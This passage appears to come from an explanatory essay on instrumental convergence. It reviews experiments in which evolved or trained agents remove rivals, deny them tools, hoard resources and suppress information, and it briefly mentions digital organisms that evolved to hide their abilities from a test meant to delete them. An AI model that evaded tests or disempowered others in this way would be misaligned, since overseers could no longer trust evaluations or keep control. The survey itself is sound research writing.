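The programming language also made a difference. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest self-copier the 2024 team could write in it was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. No self-copier arose from random code in either language, even after billions of executions, although planted ones often took over. Overwriting neighbours would have been useful in these languages too, but the search never reached that behaviour, as happened with the Khepera among its obstacles.

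### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated agents that, unlike Tierra's programs, had senses and bodies to feed. More than 60,000 of them lived at once on a grid of about a million cells. Each agent had its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. Offspring inherited their parent's numbers with small random changes. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, said that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation" (quoted in John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*).

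An agent needed water, energy and biomass, the material of its body. Every action used some water and energy. The water ran back downhill. The energy was lost, but new energy slowly grew on uneaten biomass. Total biomass never changed, and an agent could reproduce only after collecting enough extra biomass for its offspring. Agents that ran short of resources lost health and died, and the rest died of old age. A dead agent's resources stayed in its cell for others to eat.

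In the first experiment, the agents lived in a sea beside a beach and could not attack each other. Some wandered onto land, could not find their way back and died of thirst. Their deaths moved biomass from the sea to the beach, so the population in the sea slowly starved. In a typical run on a 256 × 256 grid, where agents had no compass to sense which way they were facing, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, some agents began walking inland to eat and then back to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

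Bejjani and colleagues call these trips "mining" and say mining has emerged when the biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times.

| Grid size | Runs with mining, with compass | Runs ending in extinction, with compass | Runs with mining, no compass | Runs ending in extinction, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
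| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

To test whether a large world does better only because it amounts to many small worlds running side by side, the team compared four runs at 512 × 512 with 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128. Each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining emerged in all four large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. Walsman attributes this to larger populations being less likely to die out from an early accident, which gives useful behaviour more time to become established. Larger populations also produce more mutations.

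A larger world could make up for a small network. Populations whose networks had a single layer of 32 units all died out at 256 × 256 but mined consistently at 512 × 512.

The miners took resources from dead agents. To study attacks on living ones, Bejjani and colleagues used a world that was entirely ocean and added an action that killed every agent in the 3 × 3 square ahead. They compared agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them with "blind" agents, which sensed only their own cell and compass direction.

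The agents that could see used between 1% and 2% of their actions to attack, and killed about three agents for every four attacks. Their kill rate changed little with world size, averaging 0.73 kills per attack in the largest world and 0.78 in the smallest of the four tested, 128 × 128. The blind agents' rate varied much more. It averaged 0.24 in the largest world and 0.85 in the smallest, and individual runs at 256 × 256 ranged from 0.38 to 1.07. Blind agents sometimes crowded together, and an attack in a crowd can kill several agents without being aimed.

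The paper's abstract lists predation among the behaviours that emerged and says that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. Judging by the paper's figures, the claim about world size seems to fit long-distance mining well but predation by sighted agents poorly. Sighted agents' lead in accuracy over blind agents grew with world size, but mainly because blind agents became less accurate.

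It is also unclear from the kill counts whether an attack gained the attacker food or only removed a competitor. The counts do show that agents attacked less when attacking was less useful. When the team halved the damage, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became rarer and less deadly. The population grew, and agents spent more of their time moving and eating.

Cannibalism had already emerged in an older simulated world, which Yaeger described in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994). In an early version, parents lost no energy when they gave birth, so each newborn was in effect extra food. Some of the simulated creatures began staying in one place, where they mated with, killed and ate one another. Yaeger had not intended this, and making parents lose energy when they gave birth removed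 the advantage.

All these worlds selected only for making surviving copies, which required memory, processor time or biomass. Taking those resources from others was therefore close to the selection criterion, much as guarding the queen was close to the point values in Stockfish's formula. Such populations cannot test the instrumental convergence thesis, because their members have not been selected for any other goal.

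These worlds show that an exploiter can be very simple. One in Tierra had only forty-five instructions and no representation of a goal. The results would apply most directly to real software that copies itself and competes for space on computers. Ray ran Tierra only on a simulated machine partly because evolving programs written for real computers might be hard to eradicate.

Testing the thesis itself requires agents shaped by something other than survival. One recent example is language models placed in Sugarscape, a simulated world of food and hunger. An older and simpler example is agents trained to collect apples.

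### A beam that earned nothing

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied a game called Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents move around a small grid with apples near the centre. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses reward when this happens.

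The agents' use of the beam is more informative than their apple collecting, which earns reward directly. Firing the beam benefits an agent only by leaving it alone with the apples for a while. Agents in a later hide-and-seek game gained a similar advantage by moving tools out of their opponents' reach.

Each agent learned separately, using a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of values with a neural network. Each treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. The experimenters trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under different conditions and measured aggression by how often an agent fired the beam while both were in play.

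Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but a simplified calculation shows why it happens. Suppose apples grow back at a total rate of $g$ per step and one agent can collect at most $c$ per step. Two peaceful agents collect $\min(c, g/2)$ each, while an agent on its own collects $\min(c, g)$. If removing the rival takes $k$ steps of aiming and keeps it away for $N$ steps, an attack pays when

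$$N\min(c,g) > (N+k)\min(c,g/2)$$

The table uses invented values, with $c = 0.5$, $k = 5$ and $N = 25$.

| Apples growing back per step | Apples from 30 peaceful steps | Apples from aiming for 5 steps, then 25 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 12.5 |

When apples are plentiful, the rival's share is more than the attacker could have picked up, so the time spent aiming is wasted. Removing the rival for longer makes attacking worthwhile even when apples are more abundant. If the rival stays away for 100 steps and 0.9 apples are available per step, attacking gives 50 apples, compared with 47.25 for 105 peaceful steps.

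Changes to the agents had effects that fit the same explanation. An attack takes time now and brings extra apples later, so agents with a discount factor closer to 1 were more aggressive. But when apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped an agent dodge the beam more than it helped its rival aim.

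Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple, so a small network may manage only the peaceful strategy. The effect depended on the game. In Wolfpack, another game in the same paper, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Coordination was the harder skill there, and larger networks produced more cooperation.

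Gathering is therefore reasonable evidence that removing a rival can be an instrumental subgoal. Agents were not rewarded for removing rivals, but they learned to do it when it let them collect more apples, and not when it didn't. The evidence is weaker than the Khepera's in one respect, because the same Khepera controller behaved differently with a full battery and a low one. Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each level of scarcity, so their main result shows that scarcity affects what agents learn, but not that an aggressive agent would stop firing if apples became plentiful. They say their model covers only behaviour that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation.

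Both agents in Gathering also had the same goal, which required apples. An agent rewarded for exploring the grid would gain little by removing a rival from an apple patch. Gathering shows that a harmless reward can make attacks worthwhile, but not how many different rewards would.

### When agents learn restraint

In Gathering, apples always grew back, no matter how many the agents collected. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) followed a few months later with a game in which over-harvesting destroys the supply. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch that agents strip completely stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

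An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples efficiently without destroying its supply, even though it got no reward for conservation. The apples it left kept the patch productive, and no other agent could take them, so leaving some brought it more apples in the long run.

Groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples remained plentiful. As the agents became better at collecting, they began to strip the map of apples. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through the game, and the agents collected less than half as many per game as they had when moving at random.

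From about game 1,500, the supply recovered because the agents were removing one another from play. They had a beam like the one in Gathering, which removed a rival for 25 steps. Early in training they had learned not to use it, but once apples were scarce, they learned that removing a rival left more for themselves. They then began firing when apples were more abundant too. With several agents out of play at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably and often ran out of apples before the end of the game.

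The spread of firing complicates the link between scarcity and aggression. In Gathering, attacking was pointless when apples were plentiful. In this game, too many harvesters could deplete even a plentiful supply, so agents could gain by removing rivals early. The agents did not need to understand this, because training reinforced firing whenever it led to more apples.

Perolat and colleagues also estimated the agents' incentives late in training by playing different mixtures of agents that used the beam and agents that didn't. In every mixture, an agent that used the beam collected more than one that didn't. Every agent therefore had a reason to fire, although the group's average harvest was highest when seven agents didn't use the beam. The fighting left the group better off than unrestrained harvesting did, but the agents fought more than the group needed.

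In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It learned to drive the others out of a small area and keep a healthy supply of apples there. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did. When all the agents had beams but walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agents to learn to exclude others took a disproportionate share. On one map, where one region was more productive than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Removing the walls or adding entrances made the harvest more equal.

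Later researchers have found other ways to produce restraint in groups. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) summarizes this work as showing that self-interested learners in a group exhaust a shared resource unless something guards against exploiters. Its examples are agents that learn to punish and agents that track reputations. Perolat and colleagues' beam had a similar effect, though it reduced the number of harvesters whether or not they had been greedy.

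The lone agent, the group that stripped the map and the agent that defended a territory all learned from the same reward for collecting apples. Leaving apples on the ground increased an agent's reward only when it could expect to collect them later. In a group, an agent could secure those apples by keeping others away, so the reward that led it to conserve apples also led it to exclude its rivals.

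## Pursuit, escape and the denial of tools in competitive training

In the apple games, an agent could earn much of its reward by learning to find and pick apples, whatever its rival did. In a contest with one winner and one loser, most of the difficulty comes from the opponent. The task keeps changing as the opponent also improves, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

Let $F(x,y)$ be the score that policy $x$ earns against opponent $y$. The designer chooses $F$ once and leaves it alone. But selection at time $t$ depends on the average score against the opponents available then:

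$$J_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_t}[F(x,y)]$$

Here $D_t$ is the mix of opponents at time $t$. As they improve, a policy that scored well may start to score badly. Selection then favours policies that cope with the new opponents, which changes the problem for the other side, so a fixed objective can produce an autocurriculum. But a policy can also raise $J_t$ by exploiting a weakness that only the current opponents have, so later policies are not necessarily better in general.

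### The fight over a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures that fought over a cube. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks linked by joints, and its genome specified both the body and the network that drove the joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

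$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}$$

The two scores therefore always averaged 1. Sims also gave extra credit to a creature that touched the far side of the cube, which favoured wrapping around it.

In most runs, two species of creature bred separately, and each creature competed only against the other species' best member from the previous generation. About a fifth of each population survived to reproduce. Some species took many generations to produce a member that could reach the cube. Within 10 or 20 generations, others found a fairly good method, such as falling onto the cube, rolling towards it or crawling like an inchworm.

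Once both species could reach the cube, evolution often produced ways of keeping the rival off it. Some creatures pushed their opponent away, and others covered the cube with their bodies. One nudged the cube aside and then pinned down its smaller opponent. The most successful design batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes another type, which covered the cube with a segment too heavy for the opponent to shift.

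These creatures are weaker evidence of an unrewarded subgoal than they may appear, because the fitness formula includes the opponent's distance from the cube. A creature that finishes 0.5 units from the cube, with its opponent 1.5 units away, scores 1.5. If it shoves the opponent out to 4.5 units, it scores 1.8 without getting closer. Sims wanted the formula to reward keeping the opponent away, so only the methods evolved. Most of the creatures also behaved much the same whatever their opponent did. A few could adjust, including an arm-like creature that used light sensors to follow the cube when it moved.

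In some runs the lead passed back and forth many times, and in others one species stayed ahead throughout. Sims had no overall measure of progress and judged by eye which runs were most interesting. Later experiments with robots tested whether this kind of rivalry leads to lasting improvement.

### Strategies that come back

Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) describes a chase between two simulated Kheperas, the same model of robot that had evolved to return to its charger. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but could sense the predator only within 3 or 4 cm, and not from every direction. If the predator touched the prey within 500 steps, it scored 1 and the prey scored 0. Otherwise the scores were reversed.

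Nolfi and Floreano evolved populations of 100 predator controllers and 100 prey controllers for 100 generations. They tested every controller against the best opponents of the ten preceding generations. Afterwards they tested the best predator and prey from each generation against the best opponents from the whole run. Averaged over ten runs, the later robots did no better in these matches than the earlier ones.

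The two sides kept returning to a few kinds of strategy. Predators either chased the prey or stayed in roughly one place and attacked when the prey came near. Prey either waited by a wall or kept moving fast.

| Predators | Prey | Side with the advantage | What tends to change next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | Wait by a wall | Predators | Prey start moving fast |
| Chase | Move fast | Prey | Predators start lying in wait |
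| Lie in wait | Move fast | Predators | Prey go back to waiting |
| Lie in wait | Wait by a wall | Prey | Predators go back to chasing |

Each change raises the score against current opponents, but after four changes both sides are back where they started. In the run that Nolfi and Floreano analysed most closely, fast-moving prey appeared in generation 21, vanished in generation 36, and reappeared in generations 58 and 98. Predators in the same run lay in wait from generation 10, switched to chasing in generation 38, and were lying in wait again by generation 57. An observer looking for typical predator behaviour would therefore have found lying in wait at generation 30 and chasing at generation 45.

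Populations can also lose a skill that they don't need against their current opponents. In a similar experiment that Floreano and Keller review, the predator's fitness depended on how quickly it caught the prey. At one stage the predators almost always caught the prey before they would have hit a wall, so they lost the ability to avoid walls. Later predators backed against a wall and waited for fast prey to run into them, which the experimenters called the "spider" strategy. The prey then evolved a counter to this too, and none of the strategies was stable.

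One clear benefit of competition, though, is that it can make a hard problem learnable. In a more complicated arena with obstacles, Nolfi and Floreano took the best prey from runs in which both species had evolved, and tried to evolve new predators against these fixed opponents. In 8 of 10 attempts, the best new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Nearly all the early predators scored zero, so selection had almost no differences in performance to act on. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught them at least 25% of the time in 9 of the 10 runs. This autocurriculum had started them with clumsy prey that even a poor predator could sometimes catch.

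In the reverse test, by contrast, evolution against a fixed predator always produced prey that could escape it. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that some contests may have no strategy that beats every opponent. If so, the best a population can do may be to cycle between strategies, switching quickly to whatever works at the moment.

### What it takes to make progress last

One remedy for cycling is to keep past winners and test new robots against them. When Nolfi and Floreano drew opponents at random from all earlier generations, performance improved over the run. But when the prey had a wide-angle camera, ordinary competition also led to steady improvement, and its robots tended to beat those trained against past winners. As the collection of old opponents grows, selection depends less on how well robots do against the latest ones.

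A raw fitness score doesn't show whether robots are improving, because if predators and prey improve at the same rate, both scores stay flat. Researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against earlier ones, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents. Researchers estimate global progress by testing robots against opponents they have never met, such as those from separate runs.

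Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, ran predator and prey populations for 150,000 generations. Ordinary competition produced no historical or global progress, so the earlier cycling was not just a result of stopping after 100 generations. They then tried a method that treats overfitting to opponents much as machine learning treats overfitting to training data. They evolved a few robots against ten selected opponents for 100 generations, tested them against all 80 opponents, and kept a new robot only if it ranked among the best overall. This discarded changes that helped against the ten but hurt against the rest.

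With this method, the last generation of predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, so they had improved a lot despite their low score against current prey. Global progress lasted until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The robots' behaviour also became more complex, measured by how much they varied their speed and direction from one step to the next. This measure did not change significantly under ordinary competition.

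Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared an updated form of this method, called Generalist, with three others. If the predator catches the prey at step $c$ of a possible 1,000, their fitness scores are

$$F_{\text{predator}}=\frac{1000-c}{1000}\qquad\qquad F_{\text{prey}}=1-F_{\text{predator}}$$

They ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. They then played the best predator from every run against the best prey from every run, including runs that had used the other methods.

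| Method | How it guards against cycling | Average score of its best predators |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Draws opponents at random from all past winners | 0.28 |
| Maxsolve* | Keeps up to 25,000 past winners and removes weaker ones | 0.34 |
| Archive* | Collects past winners from ten separate populations | 0.42 |
| Generalist | Checks changes against opponents not used in training | 0.57 |

All four methods led to global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved through every phase of evolution, while the others sometimes regressed. The study did not include ordinary competition without a safeguard, so it does not overturn the earlier negative result. It shows that progress can last when the selection method is designed to sustain it.

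Even the best robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator, though generally effective, spun harmlessly in place when it faced a prey that moved back and forth. A policy can improve against opponents in general and still lose badly to a particular one.

### Locking away the ramps

The best-known case of agents denying tools to their rivals comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

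At each step, the hiders received a reward of +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The first 40% of each game was a preparation phase, in which the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

The agents learned through self-play and went through six stages. The table counts games from the start of training.

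| Stage | Games played when it emerged | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Seekers chased hiders, who ran away |
| Shelters | About 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers moved ramps to the shelters and climbed in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there |
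| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter |

Locking the ramps benefited the hiders only after the seekers had learned to use them. If the seekers can see a hider for a fraction $s$ of the playing time, the hiders' average reward per step is $1-2s$. If the seekers use a ramp to get into the shelter halfway through the playing time and keep the hiders in view from then on, $s$ is 0.5 and the hiders average 0. If the hiders have locked the ramps and stay hidden throughout, they average 1.

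The preparation phase made this defence easy. The hiders could move the ramps without being seen or losing reward, and they gave up only time they might have spent on the shelter. The locking rule also helped, because it stopped the seekers from undoing the hiders' work.

The seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to get into the shelters with ramps, but the hiders needed only about 10 million to learn to counter the ramps, probably because they already knew how to carry and lock objects. A seeker had to bring a ramp to the right place, climb it and get over the wall before it gained anything.

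Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence, in which hiders locked the ramps, to be the last stage. But seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb on top of the box, and rode it to the shelter. This box surfing was possible because an agent could push itself along even when standing on something, and if it gripped the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the research that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

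The hiders also divided the work, each bringing its own boxes to where the team was building its shelter. They may not have taken account of what their teammates were doing, because agents that each fetched the nearest free box would also share the work.

The sequence depended on the scale and variety of training. The training algorithm updated the policy using large batches of recent experience, and runs with smaller batches of 16,000 or 8,000 short stretches of play never converged. These runs used the same game and reward, so denying ramps to capable seekers would still have been useful, but training never reached that stage. Agents also went through fewer stages when starting conditions varied less from game to game. In some of these simpler settings, hiders learned to carry boxes as shields and never reached the later strategies.

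Unlike the predator and prey robots, the hide-and-seek agents kept building on skills they already had. Nolfi and Floreano had suggested that a richer environment makes cycling less likely, because some skills stay useful whatever the opponent does. They tested this by evolving robots in five different arenas, which helped in some runs but improved results only slightly on average. The hide-and-seek results are consistent with their idea, since moving and locking objects was useful in almost every stage. But hide-and-seek also differed from the robot experiments in learning algorithm, scale and rules, so it is hard to say how much the environment contributed.

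Ramp defence is stronger evidence of an instrumental subgoal than anything Sims's creatures did, because the hiders' reward depended only on who could see whom. It also goes beyond gathering resources, since the hiders took the ramps mainly to stop the seekers from using them, much as agents in Gathering fired a beam to keep a rival away from apples.

It is less clear whether the hiders' policy predicted that seekers would use a ramp or had learned only that games go better when the ramps are locked at the edge. One test would be to let trained hiders watch seekers that never use ramps, and see whether the hiders stop locking the ramps away. Baker and colleagues tested how well the agents' skills transferred to other tasks, such as building a structure from a plan, and got mixed results. They suspect that the agents had learned their skills in a form that was hard to separate from the game.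 The agents' skill at locking ramps is therefore weak evidence that they would take tools from rivals in an unfamiliar setting.

### Programs that fight every earlier winner

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved competing programs like those Ray studied in Tierra, but used a language model to write them. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a game from 1984. They share a memory of 8,000 cells, and a simulated computer runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can copy itself, search for its opponents or, unlike the programs in Tierra, overwrite their code with an instruction that stops them.

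The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do. The method works in rounds.

1. The experimenters start with one warrior.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model from OpenAI, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones in the hope of improving them.
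3. Each candidate fights in a simulation with all the earlier winners. The search sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves unusual programs that may lead to something better.
4. The best warrior of the round joins the list of opponents, and the next round begins.

In a battle with $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps, the fitness of warrior $i$ is

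$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. The surviving warriors thus share a fixed amount of fitness at every step. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one stops the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its opponent 0.5. Staying alive and eliminating rivals both raise the score directly, so neither counts as an unrewarded subgoal here.

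Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9%. Each had learned to beat one opponent, like the robots that adapted to their current rivals.

The team then ran the full method 96 times, starting with a different human-written program each time. They tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that had not been used in training. On average, later winners beat or tied with more of these programs than earlier ones did. Training against more past winners also reduced cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten previous winners than when it faced only the latest one.

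The winners from different runs also became more alike in their results, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by listing each warrior's fitness against all 317 human programs. The lists from the 96 runs varied less and less over the rounds. They measured code with a text embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The variation in these embeddings stayed about the same.

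Within each run, the winners' results also changed less from round to round. That was partly to be expected, because each new opponent matters less as the list grows, but it does not explain why separate runs became more alike. The language model's habits do not seem to fully explain this either, since repeated editing by the same model should have made the code more alike too.

The effect was weak. It did not appear in every run and emerged only when the team combined many of them. They extrapolated the trend and found that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They also measured behaviour by how well a warrior did against each opponent, and two warriors could get similar results with different tactics. The evolved warriors still used a variety of strategies.

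The best warriors tended to start many processes, so an opponent had to stop every one of them to win. No single process mattered much. This fits Bostrom's caveat about software that can copy itself, although the fitness formula rewarded survival directly.

### One objective or many

Kumar and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, such as the eyes of mammals and insects. Instrumental convergence concerns agents with different goals, whereas *Digital Red Queen* varied only the starting programs and kept the same fitness formula.

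An experimenter could also evolve Core War warriors for different goals. One group might earn fitness for filling part of the memory with a pattern, another for calculating prime numbers, and a third for leaving as much memory as possible unchanged. The experimenter could then check which groups still evolved to protect themselves and attack others. The group calculating primes would probably evolve some self-protection, because a program that has stopped running can't calculate anything. The third group might do best by stopping at once, unless its warriors had to guard the memory against others.

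Hide-and-seek comes slightly closer to this test, because its two teams had opposite rewards and both learned to control boxes and ramps. Hiders used boxes to block the seekers' view, and seekers used them to get over walls. In another game that Baker and colleagues tried, the hiders had to protect food, and they learned to trap the seekers. So restricting an opponent was useful for more than one goal.

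These goals are still very similar. In each game, the other team could make an agent fail, and the designers provided objects that could stop that team. A hider without seekers would earn the full reward wherever it stood and would have no reason to touch a ramp. The range of goals for which denying tools is useful therefore depends on how often other agents get in the way, and on whether taking their tools is easier than avoiding those agents.

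## Hiding information from rivals and from tests

The hiders in OpenAI's game gained by keeping ramps away from the seekers. Agents that compete for food can similarly gain by keeping information from each other, and a group in Lausanne, Switzerland, observed this in evolving robots. In an experiment in the United States, digital organisms evolved to hide their abilities from a test that would have deleted them. Selection can produce such behaviour in agents that cannot represent what anyone else knows, though journalists described both cases as trickery.

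### Robots with blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time in a 3-by-3-metre arena. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot also had a ring of blue lights that the others could see, and there was no penalty for switching it on.

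A robot gained one point for every time step it spent at the food and lost one for every step at the poison. Each trial lasted 1,200 steps, or one minute, and the robot's score was its total over ten trials. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. If all ten robots arrived, they could average at most 0.8 points per step instead of 1, so a robot that revealed the food's location risked scoring less.

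The controller was even simpler than the Khepera's, with ten inputs feeding directly into three outputs through 30 evolved connection strengths. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched on the blue light whenever the weighted sum of the inputs was above zero. A strong positive connection from the food sensor to this third output made a robot light up at the food, and a strong negative one kept it dark there.

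Floreano and colleagues evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations in simulation, starting from random connections. Some of the evolved controllers later produced the same behaviour in real robots. Each colony had ten robots, either all clones or all unrelated. The team bred either from the 200 robots with the highest individual scores or from every member of the 20 colonies with the highest average scores. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, then repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled.

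| Robots in each colony | Experimenters bred from | What the robots evolved to do | Score compared with colonies without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Signal at the food or at the poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | The same, but with weaker poison signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | The same, but with weaker poison signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light up away from the food | Lower |

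Clones bred from the best colonies signalled at the food in 12 runs and at the poison in eight. Robots approached blue light in the runs where they signalled at the food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where they signalled at the poison. Signalling at the food worked better, averaging about 260 points compared with 197, probably because a robot could keep signalling while it fed. But no colony that signalled at the poison switched during the last 200 generations. If either the signal or the response had changed first, robots would have gone the wrong way until the other changed too.

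By contrast, unrelated robots bred on their individual scores tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 runs they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues tested for this attraction by placing a robot 50 cm from a stationary lit one and checking whether it had moved closer after ten steps. They suggest that robots first evolved to approach blue light when they still emitted it at random, because most of it came from robots gathered at the food. Lighting up elsewhere could then draw rivals away.

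Helping a clone spreads a robot's own genes, and so does helping its colony when experimenters select whole colonies. A robot gets neither benefit if it is unrelated to the others and selected on its own score. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar pattern in living bacteria, whose chemical signalling declined in a selection experiment as relatedness fell.

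### How an accidental cue faded

Two years later, the Lausanne group looked more closely at unrelated robots bred on their individual scores. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) used the same scoring, the same eight places at the food, and 100 groups of ten simulated robots. They again ran 20 repeats of 500 generations.

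In one experiment, the robots could not control their blue lights, which came on at random, half the time on average. The light still became informative because robots that found the food stayed there. After generation 2, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9, robots tended to approach the light. Biologists call information given off by accident a cue, and they call it a signal if selection has shaped it to regulate what others learn.

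To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided a robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light each contained. They then calculated $p_q$, the share of time steps in which the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, counting only the steps before the robot reached the food. The information in the light was

$$I = 1 + \frac{\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}$$

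This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its position is completely predictable from the ranking. It would be 0.12, for example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. A robot that headed for the brightest quarter would then choose correctly about twice as often as one that guessed.

In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve.

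| Generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots lit up about half the time wherever they were |
| 16 | Information peaked at about 0.12, as robots gathered at the food |
| 16 to 46 | Information fell sharply as robots lit up less, especially near the food |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| After 52 | Robots lit up less near the food than near the poison |
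| 500 | The light still carried a little information, and robots were still slightly attracted to it |

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this incomplete suppression to its benefit shrinking as it spread. A robot that lit up at the food lost points only if other robots came. As more robots stopped lighting up there, the light became a poorer guide to food and the others responded to it less, so a robot that still lit up lost little. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection was too weak to eliminate them. Mutation and selection came into balance after about 50 to 100 generations.

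Part of the evidence for this explanation is that selection against lighting up at the food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.13, and was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

Mitri and colleagues also reduced mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as we would expect if mutation had been maintaining the behaviour. But the light remained about as informative as before, because the robots also became better at finding the food and gathered there in greater numbers.

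Light could still indicate food even when robots lit up less often there than elsewhere. Suppose eight robots are at the food and each lights up 12% of the time, while the other two roam the arena and each lights up half the time. On average, about one robot is lit at the food and one elsewhere. But the food disc covers only about 2% of the floor, so light is far more concentrated there.

### Why "learned to lie" is wrong

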